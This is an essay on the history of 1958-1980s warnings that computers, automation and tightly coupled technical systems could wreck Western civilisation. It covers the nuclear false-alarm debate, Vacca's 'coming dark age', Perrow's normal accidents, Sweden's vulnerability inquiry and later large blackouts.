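# Warnings that computers would destroy Western civilisation, 1970s and 1980s

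## What the phrase meant, and the first warnings of 1958 to 1964

During the 1970s and 1980s, some scientists, engineers and journalists warned that computers would end the existing social order. Robert Parslow's *The computerized destruction of western civilization* (1980) had one of the bluntest titles. Parslow, of Brunel University in London, presented the six-page paper to others in his field that October, at the annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in Nashville. The ACM is the oldest society of computer scientists in the United States.

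"Computerised destruction" covers any course of events in which a society's own use of computers ends its existing order. The people who feared such an end disagreed about how it would come. Five routes recur in what they wrote:

- Power grids, telephone networks and other large systems become so tightly coupled through computers that a failure in one quickly causes failures in the rest, and daily life stops.
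- People come to rely on computer systems that nobody understands as a whole, and lose the ability to direct or correct them.
- Screens and home terminals take the place of meeting, and people withdraw from one another until little common life remains.
- Machines take over work faster than new work appears, and mass unemployment destroys public order.
- A warning computer reports a nuclear attack when there is none, and the country under supposed attack fires back.

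Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A blackout in one city is some reason to worry about coupled systems, but not about jobs. Writers of the period often treated several of the claims as one. In the American debate that began in 1958, warnings about nuclear error came first, and warnings about unemployment followed a few years later.

### The machines, and who wrote about them

To most people at the time, a computer meant a mainframe, a machine that filled several cabinets or a whole room. Companies, universities and ministries bought or rented them, and specialists ran them. There were not many. In February 1958 the consulting firm John Diebold and Associates finished a count of American installations, which *Computers and Automation* (1958), a monthly trade magazine from Massachusetts, reprinted in its May issue. Leaving out special-purpose military computers, the firm found 241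 large machines, 1,036 medium ones and 4,720 small ones, nearly 6,000 in all, with about 3,300 more on order. It also recalled a forecast from the late 1940s that fewer than a dozen computers would meet the needs of the whole country, so even confident forecasts from these decades may be unreliable.

A "small" computer could still be the size of a desk and cost $49,500, the price of the LGP-30 in an advertisement in the magazine's March issue. The LGP-30 had 113 vacuum tubes and memory for 4,096 words of data and program.

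Two later developments changed what people feared. The databank, the period's word for a large computer store of records about people, raised the prospect that an official could combine a person's tax, police, medical and credit files, which had been separate mainly because they were kept in different buildings. The microprocessor put a computer's central processor on a single chip. Intel, a Californian chip maker, began selling one in 1971, and small computers built around such chips (microcomputers) soon cost little enough to go into a cash register or a machine tool. Computers could now in principle threaten almost any job that involved routine work, rather than just those in departments like payroll that a mainframe could replace, which is why the fear for employment came back so strongly at the end of the 1970s.

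Most of the warnings belong to what scholars call futures literature, the books, reports, papers and articles that forecast how society will change. Research institutes wrote much of it for governments, and journalists wrote paperbacks for the public. Engineers also wrote for one another, in conference proceedings and in magazines like *Computers and Automation*. Those who warned their colleagues often asked them to stop doing something.

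### Pickering's argument, March 1958

The March 1958 issue of *Computers and Automation*, whose theme was novel applications of computers, lists fifteen applications, the last of which is "Destruction of Civilized Existence by Automatic Computing Controls". The issue also describes a Bendix G-15 that played music in a trio with an oboe and a bass viol, a University of Illinois machine that picked promising corn hybrids, a computer that played bridge, and an airborne computer that could fly a jet interceptor from take-off to touchdown.

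Edmund Berkeley was the editor who put it there. *On the Procrustean Bed* (Longo, 2013) describes him as a Harvard mathematician who became an insurance actuary, served in the wartime Navy at Howard Aiken's computation laboratory at Harvard, and left the Prudential company in 1948 to work for himself, writing, publishing and building small robots. He also helped found the ACM. In 1955 he told his Harvard classmates that Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign of guilt by association had made him speak less freely, but by 1958 he was evidently less cautious in public.

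Under the alarming heading, Berkeley reprinted two newspaper reports and added a comment. In the first report, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy each other. A censor deleted his estimate of the date. Burke expected the stand-off to last for generations, thought no amount of American money could prevent it, and thought Khrushchev too prudent to start a war. But he saw a chance that "some madman" would press the button and wipe out the Northern Hemisphere, which Americans had "got to learn to live with". He also expected more small wars. These excerpts don't mention computers. The danger Burke described was a person, and only Berkeley's heading presents it as a danger from automatic controls.

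The report on W. H. Pickering is another matter. Pickering was head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, and he knew missiles. His argument goes in steps:

1. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) with a hydrogen warhead reaches its target in under half an hour, and one push of one button launches it.
2. Strategists have concluded that the only answer is a threat of immediate and total retaliation. Since the launching sites may not survive an attack, the retaliatory missiles have to leave before the enemy's arrive. (Strategists came to call this launch on warning.)
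3. To do that, a country needs long-range radar, computers that can tell an enemy missile from a friendly aeroplane or a meteor, and a communication network to carry the order.
4. Nobody has time to check the answer. An observer who wants to go over the calculations has already lost his launching site and the war.
5. Electronic equipment fails. If international tension lasts for any length of time, a failure is "almost inevitable", and mutual destruction comes with it.

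Pickering concluded that in a few years the choice to start a war of mutual destruction would lie with "a handful of vacuum tubes and transistors" rather than with governments. He allowed that perhaps no government would ever make that choice, which was the standard reassurance of the day, but it would no longer be theirs to make.

He put no number on the risk, but the argument holds without one. If the chance of a fatal error in any month is *p*, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one such error in *n* months is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one per cent, this comes to about 11 per cent after a year and 70 per cent after ten. If *p* stays constant and above zero, an error becomes almost certain given enough time, so the risk depends heavily on how long the stand-off lasts. A stand-off lasting Burke's "generations" therefore made Pickering's problem a good deal worse.

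The state of electronics in 1958 gave him some support. In the same issue, the electronics division of Mack Trucks advertised magnetic-core units with a life expectancy above 50,000 hours, close to six years. If each unit lasted 50,000 hours and failures were spread evenly, a system of a thousand units would still lose one about every fifty hours. According to the May issue, the designers of ERMA, a machine for handling cheques at the Bank of America, wanted to use transistors but reluctantly fell back on vacuum tubes because they saw little hope of getting enough reliable transistors.

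But Pickering treated failures and false alarms as the same thing. Most faults in a warning system make it go dead or produce obvious nonsense, and neither would trigger a launch. Only a fault that looks like an attack could do that, and such faults must be much rarer than failures in general.

The claim that nobody will check the alarm matters more, and it is a prediction about how governments will arrange their forces, which electronics cannot settle. A government can have people check an alarm before any launch, or put missiles where a first strike cannot reach them, so that it need not fire within minutes. Pickering called the move to an "automatic push button era" inevitable, but the only reason he gave was the pressure of time. American warning computers raised false alarms in 1979 and 1980, but people checked them and no missile was launched. As of late 2026, the mutual destruction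 that he thought was a few years away has not happened. This is evidence against his timetable and his prediction of full automation. It shows much less about the risk in any single year, since a disaster with a small yearly risk can easily fail to occur in seven decades.

Berkeley's comment opens with the people of Pompeii, who lived normal lives under Vesuvius, thought it extinct, and were surprised when it erupted in the year 79. He then asked his readers the same question about each report. Do we learn to live with this, is the admiral (or the head of the laboratory) simply wrong, or do we do something about it? He proposed negotiation and agreement, so that "this application of computers" could never happen. This fits with an opinion that Longo quotes from 1955, when Berkeley was convinced that the Russians would never start a shooting war with the United States. Someone who believes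 that has little to fear from the danger Burke described, but the danger Pickering described still applies in full, because it doesn't depend on anyone starting a war.

### Sutro's reply, and what the ballot measured

Louis Sutro of Needham, Massachusetts, answered in the May issue. He thought Berkeley had done readers a service. He accepted the two trends he saw in the reports, toward equipment that can launch a nuclear war at the closing of a switch and toward ever more complex computer controls for that equipment, but he denied that they had to end in destruction. He cited W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), who had argued that machines could amplify human intelligence much as engines amplify muscle. Sutro wrote that it was unintelligent to join nuclear missiles to unreliable controls, but that perhaps people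 could not help it by themselves, because the evolution of their intelligence had reached a plateau. He suggested that computers assisting "men in key governmental positions" might let them act more wisely.

He admitted that the result was guesswork and offered two guesses. One was a worldwide system, still unbuilt, that would watch for preparations for war and shoot down missiles from any source. The other, more modest guess was to build redundancy into both sides' missile controls, with duplicate parts that check each other.

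Redundancy answers part of Pickering's case. Suppose that each of two warning chains has one chance in a thousand of a false alarm on a given day, and that a launch requires both to agree. If the chains are independent, the chance that both give a false alarm that day is one in a million. But they may not be fully independent. A burnt-out tube in one radar station has no effect on another, but a meteor that causes a false alarm at one radar may well cause one at an identical radar, and two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Pickering had listed meteors among the things the computer would have to recognise. Wiser leaders can help before a crisis, by negotiating or changing how the missiles are kept ready, but not during Pickering's half hour, when they have no say.

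In January Berkeley had asked readers to vote on whether the magazine should discuss the social responsibility of computer scientists. The April issue carried the first eight replies, all in favour, though their views differed. Robert Tscudin of Sappington, Missouri, wrote "By all means, raise hell!" Robert Huhn of Newark, Delaware, wanted the magazine to keep to the effects of computers on people and institutions and to leave rockets, missiles and H-bombs to those whose business they were. Norman Polster of Southampton, Pennsylvania, thought that people who believed their job was wrong should do more than keep working at it and vote against its results as citizens.

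Eight votes are hardly a sample, as Berkeley more or less conceded. In April he wrote to some 18,000 computer people and enclosed a ballot. By 23 April, two weeks later, *Computers and Automation* had 365 responses, of which 148 ignored the question. The 217 votes came out as follows:

| Answer | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discuss social responsibility | 118 | 54% |
| Stick to technical subjects | 83 | 38% |
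| Other views | 16 | 7% |

Berkeley took this as a majority of his readers, but only 1.2 per cent of recipients had voted so far. The ballot came in a letter with a request for a *Who's Who* entry and an offer of a new subscription with a free booklet, so the voters were probably people already well disposed to the magazine. Even among them, nearly two in five wanted technical subjects only. The ballot had no question about whether computers would destroy civilisation, and a reader could vote for discussion while thinking Pickering quite wrong, or agree with him but prefer to read about it elsewhere. One reader telephoned to say he would have his laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cancel its subscription.

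### The locksmith

The quarrel then moved from whether the danger was real to who had to act on it. In April Berkeley had claimed that if the art of computing vanished overnight, the threat of nuclear ICBMs would vanish too, because nothing could steer them. He was right about missiles, but not about bombers, which had pilots and had carried nuclear weapons since 1945. Still, his argument showed that computer people helped make the missile threat possible, and he concluded that a computer scientist could think about what was right, talk about it, refuse work he thought wrong and accept the results "harsh though they may be", and organise with others.

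Several readers objected. One said that computer scientists were as unqualified in social science as anybody else, and another that they had only the same responsibilities as all scientists and citizens. In the May issue Neil Macdonald, the assistant editor, replied with a parable. A stranger asks a skilful locksmith to open a safe, will not say whose it is, and offers good pay, a blindfold and some interesting scientific problems. The locksmith reflects that another locksmith would take the job if he refused. After several years he opens the safe. A few weeks later he reads that it held a mechanism for directing flying weapons at any person or city on earth, and that the stranger now gives orders to the world.

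By law, a locksmith asked to open a safe should satisfy himself that the customer has a right to it, and should take more care when the contents are worth more. Macdonald held computer scientists, physicists who made warheads and engineers who made rocket motors to the same standard. He also drafted tests for judging the customer: whether one country has armed bases around the other, whether it is expanding its forces, and whether its economy could do without preparations for war.

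Macdonald also explained how decent people avoid the question. One man works on early-warning radar, which is purely defensive. The next works on a missile to shoot down other missiles and thinks himself no worse than the man on the radar. A third works on an ICBM that will be launched only if the enemy launches first. Each step is small, and Macdonald, borrowing from a logic textbook, called this the argument of the beard. Nobody can say how many whiskers make a beard, yet beards exist. If a meteor is then mistaken for a missile, or a badly maintained computer in a distant country breaks down as Pickering had described, the fine distinctions no longer matter. Macdonald estimated that at least 20 million people would die, which he said was more than in the whole of the Second World War. That war in fact killed more than 50 million, but the error doesn't undermine his argument.

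The parable is weakest where the locksmith excuses himself by saying that another locksmith would take the job. If that is true, a locksmith who refuses loses his living and the safe still gets opened. Macdonald appealed to law and morality but never answered this objection directly. The natural answer is for the whole profession to refuse, and the closest he came to it was proposing that a committee of computer scientists study the matter.

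Berkeley continued to ask for more than a committee. According to Longo, he told the audience at the ACM's twenty-fifth anniversary in August 1972 that anyone furthering the military uses of computers should quit, and called it a "gross neglect of responsibility" that the society did not investigate whether computer applications were good or evil. People walked out, led by Grace Hopper, who had worked with him in Aiken's laboratory during the war. Parslow spoke to the society eight years later.

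### Slow institutions

Frederick B. Wood of San Jose, California, was one of the eight readers who voted yes in the April issue. He worked for IBM there, and in March 1959 he raised the subject at an engineering conference in San Francisco. Wood (1959), in *The social responsibility of engineers and scientists*, sorted the contributions to the magazine along a scale from conscientious objection to no concern with how one's work is used. He saw a single unstated hypothesis underlying them, that civilisation was in danger because social institutions take too long to adjust to new technology and use it wisely.

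This claim is more general than Pickering's, and it outlasted the quarrel. On Wood's reading, the faulty tube only triggers the disaster, which happens because a government has a weapon that acts in minutes and procedures that still take months. The same lag could do harm in other ways, such as through jobs or files on citizens. A claim this broad is also hard to refute, since people can afterwards attribute almost any bad result of a machine to slow adjustment.

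Wood's remedy was a chart on which the engineer writes down his special work, then the new devices it may lead to, then their possible social consequences. He looks for expert advice, ticking boxes for lawyers, political scientists, psychologists and others, and then chooses one of four degrees of action: inform, discuss, propose or campaign. He may stop at informing if social scientists already have the means to study the question, but he should campaign if the problem is urgent and the agencies with the money do nothing.

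Wood's worked example has aged better than the chart. In it, an engineer is connecting remote stations to a central computer, which might lead to a universal credit system where every shop, airline, doctor's office and race track has a terminal and a coded card replaces money. Wood expected the system to end armed robbery and perhaps shorten the working week for people in sales and administration. He also saw that it would keep a record of each transaction. He imagined officials discriminating against a minority whose neighbours each wanted to give a few dollars for a lawyer, and asked whether they would dare if a later official might be unable to tell support for a constitutional test case from support for subversion. After talks with his advisers, the engineer ends by asking what legal and technical safeguards would keep a dictator from ruling through control of the credit system. Wood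 was describing the databank problem before the word "databank" was common. Card payments and records of them have since become ordinary, though armed robbery has not ended.

Wood's method suits a danger that grows slowly enough for someone to commission a study, but it seems inadequate for the one that started the argument. Pickering said the world had "a very few years", while Wood advised engineers to read *Scientific American* and join a church study group on social problems.

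### Cybernation and the Triple Revolution

In the 1958 debate, unemployment came up only as a problem computers might solve. The United States was in recession and more than five million people were out of work. Macdonald urged computer scientists to use their machines on the problem, as large businesses already did when sales fell.

In 1962 the social psychologist Donald Michael suggested nearly the same thing in *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest*, a pamphlet published by the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a research institute in Santa Barbara, California. Cybernation was his word for the combination of automation and computers, in which some machines do the work and others monitor and correct them. The pamphlet already combined warnings about unemployment and loss of control. Michael argued that employers would adopt such systems because their competitors did. Factory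 workers would lose work, as would clerks and many of the middle managers who gathered information and passed it on, and retraining would help only some of them. He also expected that as governments came to plan with computers, ordinary citizens would find it harder to follow or contest decisions, and a small group at ease with the machines would grow apart from everyone else.

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner. The three revolutions were cybernation, nuclear weaponry and the movement for human rights, above all for the rights of black Americans. Most of the text concerns cybernation. The committee argued that an industrial economy distributes income mainly through jobs. If machines can produce more with fewer workers,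 people without jobs can't buy what the machines make, and poverty persists alongside unused capacity. The committee wanted to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked.

The committee argued that nuclear weapons, which could destroy civilisation but could no longer win anything, had ended war's usefulness as a way to settle disputes, just as computers were ending employment's usefulness as a way to distribute goods. The civil rights movement made the problem more urgent, because black Americans were demanding an equal place in the workforce when, by the committee's account, it was shrinking. The committee's argument is close to Wood's hypothesis, but it is larger in scale and includes a policy proposal.

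The economic argument depends on whether production was ceasing to depend on labour, which critics in the *New York Review of Books* disputed. In "The Bogey of Automation" (1965), the sociologist Daniel Bell argued that such a change should have sharply accelerated growth in output per worker, and that the figures showed no such acceleration. Herbert Simon, a founder of research on artificial intelligence, replied to Heilbroner in the same publication in 1966. Simon had high hopes for what computers would be able to do but did not expect a glut. He wrote that the economic problems of that generation and the next were problems of scarcity. The critics were right about the near term. American unemployment, which the committee had expected to rise, fell from about 5 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent by 1969, partly because of spending and the draft for the Vietnam War.

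## Breakdown of large technical systems, from 1970

On 9 November 1965 the power grid serving New England, New York and Ontario failed, and about 30 million people lost electricity, in places for fourteen hours. In the autumn of 1969 some New Yorkers could not get an available telephone line for days, and in the summer of 1970 the Penn Central railway went bankrupt. Some engineers began to ask what would happen if several such systems stopped at once.

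In *The Coming Dark Age*, the Italian engineer Roberto Vacca (1971) argued that the breakdown of large technical systems could end the industrial societies. He wrote the book in 1970, shortly before he directed the building of a computerised traffic-control system for the urban motorway in Naples. He expected the collapse to come before the end of the century and to take weeks or months once it began. He thought that half of the roughly 900 million people in Europe, the Soviet Union, North America and Japan might die, and that the dark age would last perhaps a century. He called these forecasts intuitions and attached no probability to them. In 2000 he put a re-edited English text on the web, with a note after each chapter in which he admitted many mistakes.

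### Why the systems outgrow their managers

Vacca starts from a rule of thumb in network design. To connect 100,000 telephone subscribers so that nobody ever had to wait, a company would need a line for every pair of them, or about five billion lines. Companies instead build for perhaps a fifth of their subscribers talking at once, and are content if the service copes on 364 days of the year. On the remaining day there is what Vacca calls congestion, when a caller can't reach someone whose telephone is free because other people are using the lines in between. If demand grows faster than the network, congested days become more common until most customers get poor service most of the time. He found the same pattern in roads, airports and power lines.

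New York's telephone system had broken down in this way. In 1967 the local company expected demand to rise by no more than 4 per cent the next year, and it cut $24 million from its construction budget. Then trading on Wall Street picked up, computer centres sent more data down the lines, and welfare agencies began to pay their clients' telephone bills. An advertising firm, Benton and Bowles, bought a page of the *New York Times* to list its 800 employees and explain that they still worked there, though nobody could reach them by telephone.

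Better management would have prevented some of this. The theory of stability in power networks was well established before 1965, but the engineers had set a circuit breaker near Niagara Falls at the wrong threshold. When it switched off one line, the failures that followed took four seconds, too little time for the operators to understand what was happening. Vacca worried more about cases where no theory existed. Nobody had a usable model of a whole city, or of how an overloaded system affects neighbouring ones. Designers divided a large problem into parts they could solve with simple proportional rules, and often gave the least attention to the connections between them.

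Vacca's best observation is that crossing a large city took about as long in 1970 as in 1960, despite far more cars, because drivers who had sat through a bad jam left their cars at home for a while. Average journey times therefore didn't reflect the growing number of cars that might come out on the same wet morning. By his account, a driver's journey used to take twice as long as usual about once in six months, and now did so every two weeks. But this behaviour also counts against his argument, because drivers who leave their cars at home after a jam are correcting the system without anybody managing it. In 2000 he conceded that jams didn't seem to be growing longer, more frequent or more dangerous.

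Vacca never says how large is too large, though he reports a suggested ceiling of 40 million people for a modern city. No city had then passed 20 million, and Greater Tokyo has since passed 30 million and still works. An unsigned Kirkus review of *The Coming Dark Age* complained that he offered rhetoric against large systems instead of economic analysis, and used the Penn Central railway as its example. The complaint is fair, because Vacca blames the railway's failure on its size even though he also describes lost freight cars and about $150 million put into property companies before a slump.

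Vacca expected growth to overshoot what the systems could sustain and then fall steeply, and he defined the dark age as the time from the peak until expansion began again. He welcomed support from *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and businessmen. Their computer model tracked world population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the model, population and industry collapsed before 2100 if existing trends continued. Shortage and pollution caused the collapse, and the computer only did the calculations. In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex replied in *Thinking about the Future*. When they reran the model with steady yearly improvement in finding and recycling resources and in controlling pollution, the collapse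 moved far into the future or disappeared. The forecast therefore depended on the modellers' own assumption about technical progress. In 2000 Vacca wrote that the model's predictions had failed, which was premature because the model placed the decline in the present century. As of late 2026 world population and industrial output have not collapsed.

### The death of New York

Vacca sets his example in January. The roads and railways happen to jam at the same time. The next shift of air traffic controllers at two large airports can't get to work, so the controllers on duty stay on. One of them, at O'Hare in Chicago, has been working for nineteen hours when he makes a mistake, and a DC-8 coming in to land collides with a DC-9 that has just taken off. The tangled aircraft break a high-voltage line. Its load shifts to other lines that are already overloaded, safety devices switch those off in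 turn, and seven states from Illinois to Massachusetts lose their electricity.

It is below zero and starting to snow. Snow ploughs can't get past the cars. Drivers keep their engines running until the petrol is gone, find that filling stations can't pump more without electricity, and walk away, leaving more cars in the road. Office workers who can't go home light fires to keep warm. Some fires spread, fire engines can't reach them, and a few thousand people die. By morning fifteen million people have no supplies and no news. They all try to telephone, and the network jams. Many set out on foot and die in the snow. On the second day the armed forces take charge, but the airports are closed, so they can bring in food only by helicopter. On the third day looting begins, and riots kill a few hundred people. Cold and hunger kill millions in the two weeks before things begin to move again. By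 then there are more bodies than the survivors can remove, hygiene has broken down, and bubonic plague kills half of those left.

Transport failure causes most of the damage in this story, since the traffic jam starts the chain of failures and then keeps out the snowploughs, fire engines and food. The loss of electricity makes the jam deadly. People who can't get through by telephone drive instead, which adds to the jam, and rescuers can't find out where to go.

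No computer fails anywhere in the chain. In his chapter on computers, subtitled "Unjustified Hopes and Fears", Vacca complains that managers buy a computer to avoid the work of analysing their system, and then get delays and errors at a higher price. He had a low opinion of what computers could do. In 1961 he bet Joseph Weizenbaum, an American computer scientist, that the world chess champion would still be human at the end of 1971, and he won a hundred dollars. Elsewhere in the book, computers mainly add to the load, for instance when banks send the day's accounts by telephone line in the early evening and hold up other people's calls.

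By 2000 he had changed his mind about where the danger lay. In his hindsight notes he returns several times to errors in the programs that run telephone exchanges and control systems. An AT&T failure on 15 January 1990 was good evidence for this concern. One of the company's long-distance exchanges restarted after a minor fault, and the message it sent when it came back caused neighbouring exchanges, which ran the same faulty program, to restart too. The restarts continued across the network for nine hours, and about half of the calls failed. So "computerised destruction" describes his later worry much better than it describes the 1970 book, in which he saw computers mostly as a remedy that had disappointed him.

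The chain depends heavily on the length of the blackout. Vacca writes that this one will last many days, but he gives no reason. If power returned in fourteen hours, as it did in 1965, there would be no time for hunger or plague. An earlier chapter contains a possible reason. In 1965 some power stations ran the oil pumps of their large generators from the same grid that the generators fed, so when the grid failed the bearings seized, and the machines were out of action for months. But the Federal Power Commission, the American regulator, had already recommended separate supplies for such pumps. The plague also depends on further bad luck, including infected rats and a shortage of antibiotics.

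### What coupling does to the odds

Vacca admitted that critics could call so many coincidences extraordinarily unlikely, and replied only that they were not impossible. He could have made the stronger argument that the failures were not simply coincidences, because in his own examples one failure causes another.

If two systems each fail on one day in 1,000 and are independent, both fail on the same day once in 1,000,000 days, or about 2,700 years, by the same arithmetic as for Sutro's two warning chains. If half of the first system's failures also bring down the second, both fail about once in 2,000 days, or five and a half years. The double failure is then 500 times as frequent, although each system looks about as reliable as before to the people who run it.

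The difference grows with the number of systems. Four independent systems that each fail on one day in 1,000 would all fail on the same day once in a trillion days. If the first fails at that rate and each failure brings down the next half the time, all four fail together once in 8,000 days, or about 22 years. On these figures, New Yorkers would see power, trains, telephones and water fail together three or four times in a lifetime.

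But the calculation gives only the frequency of joint failures, and Vacca's scenario requires one that lasts. If one joint failure in a hundred lasted two weeks, the four-system disaster would happen once in 800,000 days, or about 2,200 years. The disagreement with Vacca is therefore largely about how quickly people can get the systems running again.

### Normal accidents, and the reply

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, turned this kind of reasoning into a theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His main case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, in which several faults, each minor by itself, combined in a way nobody had planned for. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves shut after maintenance. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should, and then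 stuck open. A control-room light indicated that it had closed, because the light showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties of a system. Its interactions are complex if parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not intend and the operators cannot immediately see. Its coupling is tight if the process cannot be delayed, the steps must come in a fixed order and there is little slack in time or materials. An assembly line has simple interactions and fairly loose coupling. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely stops the others. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that serious accidents in such a system are "normal",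 meaning that they follow from the design, however seldom they happen. He counted power grids as tightly coupled but put them nearer the simple end, so Vacca's favourite example fits the theory only in part.

In Perrow's theory, extra safety equipment may also disappoint, because each added device can interact with the others in new ways. He did not expect much from better management either. Complex interactions require people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and he thought no organisation could have both. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict some other technologies, and tolerate and improve the rest.

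Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by looking for organisations that should have had many more accidents than they did. They studied air traffic control, a large Californian electricity company and the Navy's aircraft carriers. A carrier lands jets at short intervals on a moving deck full of fuel and weapons, with a young crew that changes constantly. The researchers found that authority followed rank in routine work but passed in an emergency to whoever knew most about the problem, and that even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained all the time, watched one another's work, and won praise for reporting their own mistakes. These findings directly answer Perrow's claim about control, because the same crew could switch between centralised and decentralised authority.

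Perrow's supporters reasonably replied that a navy can spend money on spare people and constant practice that a private utility would cut, and that a carrier can send an aircraft round for another landing attempt, which makes its coupling looser than it looks. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the handling of American nuclear weapons, including missile-warning failures, and found more support for Perrow's. A long run without a disaster is compatible with either theory, because Perrow never said how often normal accidents should occur.

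The physician Richard Cook combined Perrow's point that faults are always present with the Berkeley researchers' point that people catch most of them. According to Naked Capitalism's summary of his short article, *How Complex Systems Fail* (2015), complex systems "always run in degraded mode", with faults that nobody can afford to find and fix completely, and avoid catastrophe through backups and constant vigilance.

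However, the Berkeley evidence comes mostly from single organisations, while Vacca feared what happens between them. Nobody commands a city's electricity, telephones and roads together the way a captain commands an aircraft carrier. Later work in the same tradition, such as *Reliability and Risk*, therefore examines connected infrastructures, and includes the 2011 Fukushima disaster among the failures that spread from one system to another.

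### The Swedish committee

Sweden's government took up the problem before Perrow wrote. In May 1977 the defence minister appointed a committee to investigate the vulnerability of the computerised society and propose ways to reduce it. The Vulnerability Committee (Sårbarhetskommittén) published its report, *ADB och samhällets sårbarhet* ("Data Processing and the Vulnerability of Society"), in 1979. Its remit included war, terrorism and foreign pressure in peacetime, and it considered only harm large enough to matter to the whole country. The committee knew of no comparable public inquiry abroad.

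By then computers handled Swedish social insurance, bank payments and the distribution of goods, and controlled steelworks and paper mills. The committee interviewed large users and found these weaknesses, among others:

- Much of the country's computing took place in a few big-city centres, so that bombing, sabotage or the occupation of a small area could stop systems everywhere.
- Systems depended on data from one another, and damage or errors in one would spread to the rest.
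- Spare parts and repairs came from abroad. In a blockade, Sweden could keep its computers running at the current level for only a short time.
- Some programmers had built systems that nobody else understood, often with poor documentation. A strike by computer staff alone could have large effects, and in a war the armed forces would want many of the same people.
- Population registers linked to map coordinates would help an occupying power to find particular groups and watch their movements.
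- Many users had inadequate plans for a disaster.

The committee gave more weight to attacks than Vacca, who mentioned sabotage only as a possible final trigger for the breakdown of an already strained system. It could point to recent terrorist attacks on computer centres in Italy. It also thought that smaller, cheaper machines would help by letting users spread out their computing. The committee was too relaxed about poor hardware and software, which it did not consider a serious source of vulnerability in general, partly because of what users said in the interviews. It did warn that faults in traffic control could cause grave accidents.

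The committee wanted the state to require private companies and public bodies to obtain permits for sensitive uses of computers and to give notice of certain others. An authority would inspect and advise users. It could also set binding conditions on the contents of registers, concentration, documentation, emergency plans and processing abroad. Breaches would carry criminal penalties. The report included a draft vulnerability act. Two of the seven members, Olof Hertz and Per-Gunnar Vinge, dissented. Sweden did not pass the act and relied on advice and voluntary risk analysis instead.

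The report started an argument abroad. In *Security, Privacy, and National Vulnerability*, written at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Ware (1981) described the claim that "a computer is different" as, in many instances, a myth that hid the real issues. He argued that problems such as communication lines crossing many countries had technical or other solutions. In *Report on Vulnerability*, written for Canada's Department of Communications, Knoppers (1982) credited the Swedes with focusing the debate but found that people often heard only the worst cases. In theory, one should multiply each possible loss by its probability, but he wrote that rare events, such as a terrorist attack on a national network, were too irregular for a probability to mean anything. The same problem affects the calculation above, which assumes "half the time" although nobody had measured it. Knoppers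 still took the worry seriously, because many activities could no longer return to manual methods.

*Resiliency of the computerized society* (1983), a paper for an American computer conference, examined whether disruption in networked systems could do lasting damage to a country. It concluded that modern societies, or at least the United States, "still appear to be resilient". The word "still" was sensible, because large organisations then did much less of their work on networks than they do now.

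### The record since 1977

In his 2000 foreword, Vacca wrongly wrote that Europe had had no large blackouts and the United States none for twenty years. About three quarters of France lost power on 19 December 1978, and southern Sweden did on 27 December 1983. Two large failures hit the western United States in the summer of 1996. All four ended within about a day, which may be why he had forgotten them or never noticed. The cases below are the most useful tests of his forecast.

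| Event | Scale | Duration | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, July 1977 | About 9 million people | Up to 25 hours | The electricity company reconnected the city district by district |
| Year 2000 date change | Computers worldwide | Hours or days for most faults | Programmers had repaired most critical systems in advance |
| North-eastern US and Ontario, August 2003 | About 50 million people | Up to 4 days in parts of the US | Most places had power within 2 days, but Ontario rationed it for over a week |
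| Italy, September 2003 | About 55 million people, everywhere but Sardinia | A few hours in the north, about 18 in Sicily | Operators restarted the grid from north to south |
| Texas, February 2021 | Over 4.5 million homes and businesses | Up to 4 days | Power stations and gas supplies returned as the weather warmed |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | 78 minutes until the company withdrew the faulty file, days for many machines | Technicians repaired many machines by hand, and nearly all were back within 10 days |
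| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Over 50 million people | Up to about 16 hours | Hydroelectric stations and lines from France and Morocco restarted the grid |
| South-west Berlin, January 2026 | About 45,000 households | About 4 days | Engineers replaced burnt cables |

The New York blackout of 1977 comes closest to the disorder Vacca described. Lightning hit transmission lines north of the city, the remaining lines overloaded, and within an hour the whole city was dark. Looting began that night, in summer heat, before anyone had had time to go hungry. The police made over 3,000 arrests, and firemen dealt with about a thousand fires. There had been hardly any looting in the blackout of 1965. The technical failure was much the same both times, so the difference must lie in the state of the city, which Vacca's chain of events doesn't take into account. In 1977 New York was nearly bankrupt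 and had high unemployment.

A computer failure did contribute to the blackout of August 2003. The alarm program at an Ohio electricity company stopped working, and the operators didn't notice for over an hour, while overloaded lines sagged into trees and shut off automatically. Common Dreams' *Shedding Light on the Massive Power Blackout* (2003) made the same point as Vacca, that daily life had become vulnerable to small shocks and seemingly trivial failures. Epidemiologists later estimated that the blackout caused about 90 deaths in New York City, many more than anyone had counted at the time. Six weeks later a line in Switzerland touched a tree. The Swiss and Italian operators had 24 minutes to reduce the load on the other lines but did too little, and almost all of Italy lost power.

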